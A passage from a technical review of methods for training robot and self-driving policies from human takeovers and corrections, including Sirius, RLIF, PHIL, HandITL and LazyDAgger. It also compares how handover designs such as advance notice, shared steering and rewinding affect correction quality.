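| + labels for the second before takeover | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
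| + practice in reconstructed scenes | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

The expert's corrections raised the average time to collision by 0.33 seconds, and labelling the one second before each correction raised it by a further 0.46. Since the expert's driving was sound, the further gain suggests that training a policy only on what happens after a takeover leaves out something important. However, the labels increased the share of completed routes by only 0.3 percentage points, less than one of the 220 test routes. Staying farther from other vehicles gives a larger safety margin but doesn't necessarily prevent more failures.

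The model did best when takeovers and the seconds before them made up 20% of the examples in this stage of training. It did worse as that share increased, and worst at 100%.

### Trusting some parts of a recording less

Moving a correction earlier requires a guess about what the person would have done. It is safer to assume only that the system's behaviour just before the takeover was bad. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, introduced this approach as Expert Intervention Learning, and Spencer and colleagues extended it a year later. The method learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. Training adjusts the costs to satisfy three conditions as far as possible:

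- Q(s, a) ≤ B while the person leaves the system alone. B is the limit of what they tolerate, which Spencer and colleagues set to zero.
- Q(s, a) > B for the last part of the system's driving before a takeover and, if the engineer chooses, for the first part of the correction.
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every action a that the person takes and every alternative a′.

The third condition applies to the whole correction, including any part marked as bad. Suppose a driver has just taken over and brakes too hard. The method might give hard braking a cost of 1 and every other action a cost of 3. The situation counts as bad because all of these costs are above zero, but the policy will still brake hard because that action has the lowest cost. Marking the start of a correction as bad therefore accounts for the driver taking over late, but it doesn't keep the policy from learning the driver's clumsy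 actions.

In a driving task, a policy learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about one minute of human control. But the engineer has to choose what fraction of the system's driving to mark as bad. Marking the last tenth means one second of a ten-second run but ten seconds of a 100-second run. Learning from Delayed Interventions replaces this guess with the supervisor's own rating of how late they intervened.

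Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, use a simpler rule in their system Sirius, which keeps behavioural cloning but gives each example a weight. They divide the data into demonstrations, corrections, the robot's own actions, and the robot's last 15 actions before each takeover. Those 15 actions take about two seconds, the average reaction time of their operator. If a category makes up a share P of the data and the engineer wants it to have a share P* of the influence on training, each example gets the weight

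w = P*/P

Sirius raises the share of corrections to half of the total, reduces the share of actions just before takeovers to zero, and leaves demonstrations at their original share. The robot's other actions make up the rest. The table applies these shares to an invented dataset.

| Category | Share of data | Share of influence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |
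| Robot's actions just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot's other actions | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |

An earlier method, Intervention Weighted Regression, had already given corrections half of the influence on training, but it treated all other data alike. Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on four tasks, such as inserting gears and packing a coffee pod. They report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best existing methods. In simulation, performance fell when they trained on the actions before takeovers, or when they gave corrections much more or much less than half of the influence.

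Those tests support ignoring the last two seconds before a takeover, but that length was based on one operator's reaction time. Each task had a single operator, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results may reflect that person's skill and risk tolerance. If a supervisor reacted more slowly, some of the robot's mistakes would fall before the two-second window and keep a positive weight in the training data.

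Sirius also gives extra weight to any clumsy actions in the corrections. If the person is clumsy for the first fifth of each correction, clumsy actions make up 2% of the dataset in the table but get 10% of the influence. This may do little harm when a robot arm can pause while its operator gets ready, but it is a poor way to weight corrections from drivers who have just grabbed the wheel.

Later systems built on Sirius were mostly designed to reduce supervision. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) uses recorded interventions to train a monitor that predicts failures, so a person doesn't have to watch constantly. *ARMADA* (2025) also detects failures automatically. Over three rounds, the share of human control fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 with Sirius. ARMADA had more room to improve because it started from a higher share, partly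 because it rewinds the robot before a correction.

### Learning from the decision to take over

A person can often tell that a system is making a mistake even if they can't correct it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying this would teach the car to slam on the brakes, when it should learn to avoid getting so close.

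One method uses the takeover itself as the training signal. The system's last action before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to cause as few takeovers as possible. The person's actions also go into the dataset, but the policy doesn't have to copy them.

This helps when the person takes over late, because earlier actions also receive the penalty, discounted by a factor γ for each step in between. If γ is 0.99 and a mistake happens 20 steps before the penalised action, the mistake receives 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 of the penalty. The engineer doesn't have to know how late the person was. But the system needs enough experience to work out which of the 20 steps was the mistake, and then has to find a better action by trying alternatives.

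Luo and colleagues tested the method with simulated supervisors of varying skill. A supervisor usually stepped in when its own action was better than the robot's by more than a set margin, and occasionally at other times. A supervisor could be better at judging actions than at controlling the robot. The table shows the results for a robot hand that has to rotate a pen, where a very good policy scores 100.

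| Supervisor's own score | HG-DAgger (copies corrections) | RLIF | RLIF with takeovers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| About 40 | 60 | 81 | 34 |
| About 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |

With RLIF, a robot reached a score of 64 even though the expert supervising it scored only about 10. This worked because the supervisor stepped in at informative moments. When takeovers came at random, RLIF did no better than copying the supervisor, and with the most skilled supervisor it did much worse.

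Luo and colleagues also compare the two approaches mathematically. Let V* be the value of the best possible policy, V_act the value of the policy the person follows when in control, and V_judge the value of the policy they use as a standard when deciding whether to step in. Then RLIF's policy falls short of the best one by at most

min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_act) + δε/(1 − γ)

Here δ is how much worse an action must be than the person's own before they step in, and ε is how often the trained policy acts differently from the person or their standard. For copying, the limit is V* − V_act plus the same kind of extra term. Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the person's driving is worth 60, and the standard they judge driving by is worth 90. Without the extra term, the limit is 10 for RLIF and 40 for copying. The result assumes the person would be satisfied with their own driving if they were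 supervising it.

On a real robot arm with a human operator, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded every time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes. It also unfolded a cloth 95% of the time after seven rounds.

These results don't show how well the method works when supervisors intervene late. The simulated supervisors reacted to the robot's current action, whereas the people Teegavarapu and colleagues studied tended to wait until the robot had stopped making progress. Long and variable delays would weaken the link between a mistake and its penalty.

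Earlier work had already penalised interruptions. Luo and colleagues mention a navigation robot from 2020 that learned to predict where its user would stop it and avoided those situations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) also penalised actions that triggered an intervention, but an automatic rule decided when to intervene. The paper found that the trained policy's performance is limited by how often the rule would interrupt even the best policy. The same limit should apply when a person interrupts good driving.

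A recent method tries to keep the supervisor's habits from distorting what the robot learns about its task. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, train a model to predict the probability of a takeover at the next step. The robot is less likely to choose an action if this probability is high, but the prediction isn't used in its estimate of how valuable the action is for the task. A robot hand trained this way succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts to pick up an object and put it in the right place, compared with 18 of 30 for a similar method without the predictive model. On a drawer-opening task, humans controlled 1.8% of steps at the end of training instead of 11.3%.

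Yin and colleagues used one operator, who followed a fixed rule and took over only when the robot was about to drop the object or leave its workspace. Such takeovers are more consistent than those of ordinary drivers. They also trained each policy only once per task.

Other researchers have replaced most human corrections with automatic ones. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that decides whether a robot should follow its own policy, return to the path of a successful demonstration, or run a program written for the task. People controlled the robot only 0.77% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard method, and the average success rate rose from 83.7% to 89.7%. This avoids flawed human corrections, but it requires a demonstration or program that suits the situation. Engineers can provide these in advance for a robot that inserts USB plugs, but not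 for every emergency on a public road.

### Which method fixes which fault

The table compares how the methods deal with late takeovers, clumsy actions in the first seconds, and takeovers that weren't needed.

| Method | Late takeover | Clumsy first seconds | Needless takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking (Bi and colleagues) | Moves the response earlier | Spreads the first action over earlier steps | Copies it |
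| Scored paths (Ren and colleagues) | Offers paths that respond earlier | Copies them | Can restore the system's plan, but only before the takeover |
| Stretched speed profile (Schwager and colleagues) | Stretches the response backwards | Halves the change in speed | Copies half of it |
| TakeVLA (Gao and colleagues) | Adds instructions for the second before | Uses an expert that isn't clumsy | Not tested |
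| Expert Intervention Learning (Spencer and colleagues) | Marks the system's last actions as bad | Copies them | Marks good driving as bad |
| Sirius (Liu and colleagues) | Ignores the system's last actions | Gives them more weight | Gives it more weight |
| RLIF (Luo and colleagues) | Penalises the actions that led to it | Doesn't have to copy them | Penalises good driving |

Every method addresses lateness, but they give the policy different information. Ignoring the two seconds before a takeover, as Sirius does, keeps the policy from copying the system's mistake but doesn't show it what to do instead, so the policy has to generalise from similar situations in the rest of the data. Expert Intervention Learning and RLIF also give it a signal that the mistake was bad. Backtracking and Ren and colleagues' method supply a replacement for the mistake, which teaches the policy more if the replacement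 is right but does more harm if it is wrong.

RLIF is the most promising of these methods for dealing with clumsy corrections, because its policy can improve on the person's actions. Q-OIL has a similar advantage, since it treats corrections as suggestions to try out. But RLIF's reward doesn't directly discourage clumsiness. A jerky manoeuvre and a smooth one earn the same reward if neither leads to a takeover, so the policy learns to drive smoothly only if people step in when it drives jerkily.

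Needless takeovers are the hardest to repair, because most of these methods assume that the person had a good reason to step in. Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry, and its nervous driver interrupts 30% of sensible lane changes but never takes over when the car stays in its lane. Under RLIF, changing lanes has an average penalty of 0.3 and staying has none. The reward doesn't include the time lost, so the car learns to stay behind the lorry. If the driver interrupted both choices equally often, the penalties would be equal and would only slow learning.

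Ren and colleagues' method could handle part of this case. Before the takeover, the recorded path shows the car starting to change lanes and then swerving back. The scorer can replace that path with the model's own plan to complete the lane change. But after the takeover, the recording shows the driver steering back into the original lane, and the model is still trained to copy that.

Removing needless takeovers before repairing the rest may be easier. In Schwager and colleagues' experiment, the system learned from every intervention, including accidental ones, and the affected drivers found it irritating to undo what it had learned. The researchers recommend classifying interventions automatically and learning only from those a driver repeats at the same place over several drives. This rule suits a commuter who always wants to take the same bend faster, but it would discard a single swerve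 around a cyclist, so safety-related takeovers need a different test.

The methods also differ in risk. RLIF has to try out new behaviour under supervision, which is acceptable for a robot arm inserting a peg but much less so for a car in traffic. Luo and colleagues leave the safety of this exploration to future work. Ren and colleagues' method needs only stored recordings, so a manufacturer can use it on data from cars already on the road and test the new model in simulation before any customer uses it.

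## Which ways of handing over control give better corrections?

Some ways of handing over control make people steadier just after a takeover, and others lead to better-trained robots, but few experiments have measured both. Showing operators what a robot is about to do has given some of the most promising training results, although the benefit depended on how the engineers used the corrections. Smoother switching clearly helps people control robot hands, but its developers have not compared robots trained on smooth takeovers with robots trained on abrupt ones.

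### Giving drivers more notice

If a self-driving car can predict where it will need the driver, such as at a motorway exit, it can ask them to take over well in advance. Pampel, Large and colleagues compared 5 seconds' notice with 50 in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*. Sixteen people sat in a simulated car that drove itself through a motorway traffic jam at 40 mph. Each took over four times, twice with each length of notice, and played Tetris on a tablet before half of the takeovers. The traffic cleared just before they took control. Drivers could not take over until the notice ran out, so differences in when they chose to act could not affect the comparison.

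Drivers with 50 seconds' notice sped up sooner than those with 5 seconds' notice. They averaged 63.9 mph over the first minute, compared with 60.7 mph, and the difference had shrunk by the end of that minute. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the extra time helped drivers prepare for the change in traffic. If so, a policy that copied drivers with short notice could learn to hesitate on a clear road.

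Longer notice didn't significantly improve lane keeping. Unexpectedly, drivers who had not been playing Tetris were less steady in the first five seconds of manual driving than in the next five, whichever notice they got. After the short notice, they were still becoming steadier 20 to 25 seconds in. Drivers who had been playing showed no such clear change.

This is weak evidence that distraction helps. The statistical tests measured changes over time within each condition and did not directly compare distracted drivers with undistracted ones. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game may have kept people alert, or that the undistracted drivers turned the wheel in an attempt to take over early. In the second case, locking drivers out of the controls would have caused the unsteadiness. Pampel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers kept to their lane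 better when they chose their own moment to take over. A real car can give drivers both plenty of notice and a free choice of when to take over.

However, a system can give notice only if it knows that it will need help. A supervisor who spots an unexpected error gets none.

### Showing operators what the robot will do next

An operator can see some errors coming if the robot's planned movements are visible. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop). The operator wears a headset that draws the robot's next 30 movements, which take 1.5 seconds, as coloured trails around the real robot. The trails update every half second. For example, if they show the robot heading for the pot before it has picked up the carrot, the operator can hold a trigger to take over before the mistake happens.

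PHIL also records what the robot would have done. While the person is in control, the policy keeps proposing movements without carrying them out. The software pairs each rejected proposal, A⁻, with the 30 movements that the robot actually made from that moment, A⁺. If ℓ(A) measures how badly the policy predicts a sequence of movements, training reduces

−log σ(β[ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)])

Here σ converts a number into a probability, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.69 if the policy predicts both sequences equally well, and 0.13 if its error is two units lower for the correction. This method, called preference training, therefore teaches the policy to prefer the correction to its own proposal, while ordinary imitation teaches it only to copy the correction.

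On average, robots trained with PHIL succeeded in 70.3% of tests with one type of policy, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With a large pretrained policy, the figures were 76.9% and 57.8%. But the two methods differ both in how people make corrections and in how the robot learns from them, so Jiang and colleagues also tested these two differences separately. The table shows success rates averaged over four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. Each figure represents 100 test runs.

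| Corrections | Copying the corrections | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Without a preview | 37% | 31% |
| With a preview | 40% | 54% |
| Mixture of both | 52% | 12% |

The preview made little difference when the robot learned by copying the corrections. The success rate rose from 37% to 40%, which is only three more successes, and towel folding got worse. With preference training, the preview raised the success rate on every task. This may be because a late takeover starts the comparison after the mistake, so the robot learns which recovery to prefer instead of how to avoid the mistake.

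The mixture gave the best results for copying, which suggests that examples of recovering from errors are still useful. It gave by far the worst results for preference training, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain why. Each condition used only five episodes of correction, so the results may depend heavily on which mistakes occurred.

Earlier takeovers had a clearer effect on what the robots copied. Robots trained on corrections made without a preview often carried out recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. These movements were about ten times rarer in robots trained on corrections made with a preview. They were rarer with both training methods and on all four tasks, although Jiang and colleagues counted them only in successful runs. Late corrections can therefore teach a robot unnecessary movements even if they don't lower its success rate.

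Just before each update, the preview shows the operator only one second ahead, so a person who needs a second to notice the problem and press the trigger will take over just as the mistake begins.

### Sharing the steering wheel

In most experiments with drivers, the person gets full control of the steering at once. *Highly Automated Driving*, a master's thesis by van Dintel (2019), tested a less abrupt method called haptic shared control, in which a motor keeps pushing the steering wheel towards the system's target path with a force the driver can feel and push against. When the driver took over, this force dropped and stayed at the lower level until the driver switched it off or handed back control.

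The analysis covered 30 drivers in a moving simulator at 100 km/h. They played Angry Birds until the car asked them to take over, either five or seven seconds before it would hit a stationary car. They then had to change lanes. Each driver took over ten times with shared steering and ten times with an instant transfer.

With shared steering, drivers' paths varied less around their own average path, their peak sideways acceleration was lower, and they steered clear of a collision sooner. But they passed closer to the stationary car, and they struggled against the system's force more with five seconds' notice than with seven.

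The timing of the guidance probably explains both problems. The system always guided the car through a four-second lane change. Drivers with five seconds' notice took about two seconds to respond, so they reached the obstacle only three seconds into the lane change. Drivers with seven seconds' notice took about 2.7 seconds to respond, which left 4.3 seconds, enough to complete it. Van Dintel recommends guidance that adapts to how urgent the situation is.

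The advantage over an instant transfer is not well established. A logging error gave drivers five seconds' notice instead of seven in 45 of the 150 less urgent takeovers with instant transfer, so van Dintel had to reclassify those takeovers as urgent. An earlier study by Kondo, Wada and Sonoda, which the thesis cites, found no significant advantage in lane keeping over a similar instant transfer.

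Shared steering also makes the recordings harder to interpret. Suppose a driver acting alone would turn the wheel 20 degrees, but the system's force limits the turn to 15. A policy trained on the wheel's angle would learn 15 degrees, which is partly a result of the system's force. The motor's steady pull may also partly explain the steadier paths. To use these corrections, engineers would need to record the driver's force separately and estimate what the driver would have done without the motor. Van Dintel did not train a policy on the recordings.

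### When matching the robot's hand spoils the recording

Abrupt switching causes particular trouble with robot hands. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses robot hands with 20 joints each. The operator wears gloves, and each position of their fingers corresponds to a fixed position of the robot's fingers. If the robot is gripping a marker while the operator's hand is open, an immediate switch makes the robot open its hand and drop the marker.

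The switch also puts misleading actions into the training data. After taking over, the operator closes their hand to match the robot's earlier grip. The recording shows the robot opening and closing its fingers, although the operator only wanted to restore the grip and perhaps move the marker slightly to the left. A policy trained to copy the recording learns to loosen its grip in similar scenes.

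Zhu and colleagues use a three-step procedure to avoid this:

1. Rewind. The system stores the robot's positions over the last five seconds. The operator picks a moment before the mistake, and the robot moves back to where it was then.
2. Align. A display shows the operator's pose beside the robot's, and the operator matches it before taking over.
3. Blend. Over two seconds, the command to the robot's hand shifts from the last one before the takeover to the operator's live command.

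If s is the number of seconds since the takeover, the blended command is

(1 − s/2) × last command + (s/2) × operator's command

Suppose the robot's finger joint is bent by 60 degrees when the operator takes over, and the operator's finger is bent by 50. The robot's joint moves to 57.5 degrees after half a second, 55 after one second and 50 after two.

Rewinding deals with late takeovers, because the correction starts before the mistake has grown. Aligning keeps the catching-up movements out of the recording. Blending prevents a sudden jolt, but it doesn't make the training data cleaner, because Zhu and colleagues record the operator's live command instead of the blended one. In the example, the recorded command jumps to 50 degrees while the robot's joint is still at 60. The quality of the recording therefore depends on how well the operator aligned their hand before taking over.

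Zhu and colleagues began with 200 demonstrations per task and added two rounds of 50 corrections. On the task of passing a marker from one hand to the other, the success rate rose from 10% to 65% after the first round and to 70% after the second. On all four tasks where they used the procedure, corrections helped more than the same number of extra demonstrations, but they took about twice as long to collect (3.9 working hours per 100, compared with 2.0).

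These results don't show that the procedure itself was responsible. Zhu and colleagues did not train a robot on corrections made without rewinding, aligning or blending, and in other experiments corrections made without this procedure have beaten extra demonstrations.

A robot can retrace its own movements, but it can't always put objects back where they were. Zhu and colleagues couldn't use automatic rewinding when the robot was rotating a marker between its fingers, because moving the fingers back would not return the marker to its earlier position. Also, because the rewinding is automatic, the recording doesn't show how to recover. In *RaC*, operators bring the robot back to a familiar situation themselves before they correct the task, so the recording includes the recovery.

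### Copying only the operator's movements

The method in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, called HandITL, removes the need to match the robot's hand. It ignores the position of the operator's hand at the takeover and copies only how the hand moves from then on. In simplified form,

robot's position = robot's position at takeover + operator's movement since takeover

If the robot's finger is bent 60 degrees and the operator's is bent 20, the robot's finger doesn't move at the takeover. When the operator bends their finger five more degrees, the robot's finger goes to 65. Ordinary remote control would have sent it to 25. The full method uses fingertip positions instead of the angles of single joints. It also keeps the robot's fingers from colliding and helps them close firmly when the operator pinches.

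Two operators tested taking over from the AI while the robot was holding a bread clip or an electric drill. Compared with ordinary remote control, HandITL reduced the sudden change in the command sent to the robot's hand by 99.8% for the bread clip and 99.0% for the drill. The robot often dropped the object or released the drill's trigger under ordinary control, but it kept a stable grip in nearly all the trials with HandITL.

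In the test that left out the switch of control, operators picked up and placed small parts in 42.8 seconds on average with HandITL and 52.9 seconds with ordinary control. Over ten trials, they had to retry a grasp once with HandITL and eight times with ordinary control. But they pressed the drill's trigger in only eight of ten trials with HandITL, compared with all ten under ordinary control. Although HandITL removes the jolt at the switch, the operator's fingers no longer correspond exactly to the robot's, and operators sometimes needed a moment to get used to this. Drivers have a similar problem when a car responds differently from how they remember.

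The researchers then trained robots on one hour of corrections made with HandITL, mixed with 20 hours of earlier demonstrations. On three long tasks, such as taking an assembly apart with a drill, these robots scored 19% higher on average than robots trained on an extra hour of demonstrations instead. The researchers did not train a robot on corrections made by abrupt switching, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the smooth switch.

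### Full control or small adjustments

After a takeover, the person can either have full control or adjust what the system is doing. Kelly and colleagues argue for full control because people who know they have only partial control tend to respond more strongly, as pilots sometimes do when an automatic system also acts on their controls. The person and the system can then work against each other.

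Kelly and colleagues tested this argument by comparing HG-DAgger with the original DAgger. A car had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. All the policies started from the same 10,000 recorded actions, and each method added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. Under DAgger, the car had an 85% chance of carrying out the expert's action at each step in the first round, falling to 44% by the fifth.

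In simulation, HG-DAgger's policies learned faster and more steadily to avoid crashing or leaving the road. DAgger's performance became unstable in the later rounds, when the expert had the least control. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to the perceived lag in the controls, but they did not directly measure how well the expert steered. HG-DAgger also collected data from different situations, which could explain part of the difference.

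Kelly and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real car and simulated obstacles. The policy trained with HG-DAgger never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, while the policy that only copied demonstrations collided once and left the road six times. The HG-DAgger policy's steering was also 21.1% closer to a human driver's than the DAgger policy's was. They acknowledge that the test was too short for firm conclusions.

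This argument against random switching doesn't rule out every form of shared control. Kobayashi (2026) found in *CubeDAgger* that a gradual compromise could work better than switching. The person gives commands throughout, and the robot combines them with suggestions from ten versions of its policy. The person's commands count for more when the policy is uncertain or when its suggestions differ greatly from what the person wants.

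Kobayashi had a person teach a four-legged robot to scoop up three balls with a net. One method used a safety rule to switch control between the person and the policy, and the policy kept control for much of the early part of each episode. The person exaggerated their movements to get control back, and when the switch came, the robot lurched and sometimes hit the walls. Because the method adds the person's commands to the training data, it would also have taught the policy these exaggerated movements.

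With the gradual compromise, the person completed three 30-minute training sessions comfortably. The resulting policies scooped up all three balls in eight of 15 tests. The policy trained by switching never did, but Kobayashi ended that experiment after one session because it was so demanding for the operator. In three simulated tasks, the compromise also produced policies that coped better with disturbances, although programs acted as the experts. Its main drawback is that the person has to operate the robot all the time instead of only when something goes wrong.

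Small adjustments require less of the person. HandITL has a mode in which the policy stays in charge and the operator's wrist movements slightly change the path of the robot's arm. Robots trained on an hour of these adjustments generally scored higher than robots trained on an hour of full takeovers. The researchers attribute this to small adjustments keeping the robot close to situations it reaches by itself. This is the most direct comparison of the two approaches, but each policy was tested only ten times on each task. *Compliant Residual DAgger*, in which the person pushes a handle on a moving robot, relies on the same idea.

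Adjustments are a poor choice when the whole plan is wrong. If a car is heading for a stopped queue without braking, a slight change of speed won't prevent a crash. An adjustment may also have no lasting effect if the system returns to its original plan. In one recording by Schwager and colleagues, a driver pressed the accelerator four times because the car kept slowing down again. HandITL also offers full takeovers, so the operator can choose whichever suits the problem.

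The two approaches also require recording different data. When the person makes a small adjustment, the useful example is the robot's combined movement, because the adjustment means little by itself. If the person gives complete commands, as in Kobayashi's method, the useful example is the person's command, because the policy partly determines the robot's movement.

### When to hand control back

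A person who hands back control too early leaves the system with a problem it can't handle. In human-gated learning, the person has to decide when it is safe to hand back. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) points out that this requires guessing what the robot will do next. PHIL makes this easier because its preview of the robot's plan keeps updating during the correction. The operator lets go of the trigger when the plan looks right, and the training doesn't treat that last plan as a mistake.

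LazyDAgger lets the system decide when to switch control. The robot estimates how much its next action would differ from the supervisor's and hands over control if the estimate exceeds a limit. While the supervisor is in control, the robot can measure the real difference, and it takes control back only when that difference falls below a second, lower limit.

Suppose the robot asks for help at a difference of 10 degrees and takes control back at 3. If the difference hovers between 9 and 11 degrees, the supervisor stays in control. With a single limit of 10, control would keep passing back and forth. A thermostat also uses two limits, to avoid constantly switching the heating on and off.

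In three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger reduced switches by 60% compared with SafeDAgger, an earlier method with a single limit. In an experiment with a real robot handling fabric, it also reduced switches by 60%, and the success rate was 60% higher. However, LazyDAgger also adds random variation to the supervisor's movements so that the robot sees more situations, which may account for some of the improvement. The supervisors in the simulated tasks were programs, so those results don't show that people make better corrections when they switch less often.

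It would be risky to return control to a car whenever the driver and the system agree. Both may steer in the same direction for a moment even though the driver hasn't seen a cyclist and the system hasn't detected one. The driver also has to know that the car is back in control, or nobody may be watching the road.

Methods also differ in when the recording ends. The operators in Zhu and colleagues' experiment finished the task themselves, while *RaC* stops recording as soon as the correction is complete. PHIL's 30-movement sequences can include some of the robot's own actions after the operator lets go. If a robot operator aligned their hand before taking over, stopping early avoids collecting more examples of things the robot can already do. If a driver has just grabbed the wheel, stopping early may leave a recording of only the period right after the takeover. Drivers should therefore keep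 control until their driving has settled, even if the original problem was over in three seconds.

### How often control should change hands

Each switch costs the supervisor time. Hoque and colleagues express the total burden as

burden = L × number of switches + number of actions

L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Each takeover has two switches, one at the start and one at the end. If L is 5, ten takeovers of two actions each take 5 × 20 + 20 = 120 units of time. Two takeovers of ten actions each also give the human 20 actions, but take only 5 × 4 + 20 = 40 units.

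Frequent switching should also lower the quality of drivers' corrections, because each takeover begins with a period that gives poor training data. Suppose this period lasts ten seconds. Ten takeovers of 15 seconds each give 150 seconds of data, including 100 seconds from these periods. Two takeovers of 75 seconds each give the same amount of data, but only 20 seconds come from these periods.

Ten short takeovers can show how to correct ten different mistakes, while two long ones may show only two corrections followed by ordinary driving. The best length depends on how long people take to settle after taking over and how varied the system's mistakes are. Long takeovers make more sense for drivers on a fast road than for robot operators who can prepare before they take control.

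Engineers can also reduce the number of switches without making each takeover longer. In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) penalize a simulated car for takeovers during training, so it learns to avoid situations in which its supervisor would step in. They do this partly because long periods of supervision can exhaust people. This makes supervision less tiring, but engineers also collect fewer corrections as the system improves.

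### Better control and better training data

The table separates the effects on the person's control from the effects on the trained policy.

| Method | Effect on the person's control | Effect on the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | Drivers sped up sooner but didn't keep to their lane better | Not tested |
| Preview of the robot's plan | Not measured | Fewer needless recoveries; higher success with preference training |
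| Shared steering | Steadier path, but less room around the obstacle | Not tested |
| Rewind, align and blend | Not measured | Corrections beat demonstrations, but nobody tested the procedure separately |
| Copying only the operator's movements | Much smaller jolts and fewer failed grasps | Corrections beat demonstrations, but there was no comparison with abrupt switching |
| Uninterrupted control | Not measured | Fewer crashes and road departures than with random switching |
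| Gradual compromise | Operators found it comfortable | Better results than with switching, in a small test |
| Separate limits for takeover and hand-back | Not measured | Higher success with fewer switches |

Better control doesn't guarantee better training data, as the mixed recordings from shared steering show. A method can also improve a policy by collecting data from more useful situations, even if people's movements are just as clumsy.

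A direct test would have the same people correct the same system with each of two switching methods, for the same length of time. Researchers would score the corrections, then train one policy on each set in the same way. Jiang and colleagues came close with their test of the preview, but they didn't score how well people controlled the robot.

### What would work on the road

A preview of the car's plan might help supervisors, who often get no notice. If the test-track drivers had seen that their car would drive straight on, they might not have trusted it to avoid the inflatable car. Ren and colleagues' six-second plans would also show more than the 1.5 seconds in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. But drivers would have to look at the preview without losing track of the traffic, and the experiments with robot arms don't show whether they could.

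Matching the driver's hands to the car is usually easy because in most cars the steering wheel turns with the front wheels. In a simulator that breaks this connection, such as the one Johns and colleagues used, drivers can have the same trouble as operators of robot hands.

Pedals are harder to match. A car may be cruising at 70 mph with the driver's foot off the accelerator, and it may slow down after the takeover while the driver finds the right pressure. Pipkorn and colleagues suspected this happened in their test-track study. The car could instead hold its speed until the driver presses the pedal far enough to maintain it, much as HandITL holds the robot's fingers still until the operator moves.

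A gradual transfer must not delay an emergency response. During a two-second transfer at 20 m/s, a car travels 40 metres while the driver has, on average, only half the control. The driver's braking should therefore take effect immediately, even if control of the steering transfers more slowly.

Engineers can't rewind a real drive, but they can reconstruct the scene in a simulator, as Ren and colleagues already do to test their driving models. A driver could enter the reconstructed scene five seconds before the original takeover, with their hands on the wheel and a clear view of the traffic, and show how to handle the situation without rushing. Li and colleagues did something similar with a robot arm by having an operator take over from restored moments in a simulation.

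Such corrections wouldn't be late or affected by surprise, but they would have other faults. A cyclist in one of Ren and colleagues' reconstructions wouldn't react if the driver slowed to let them pass. Drivers may also steer and brake differently in a simulator. Engineers could check for this by having the same people drive ordinary stretches of the route in both the simulator and a real car.
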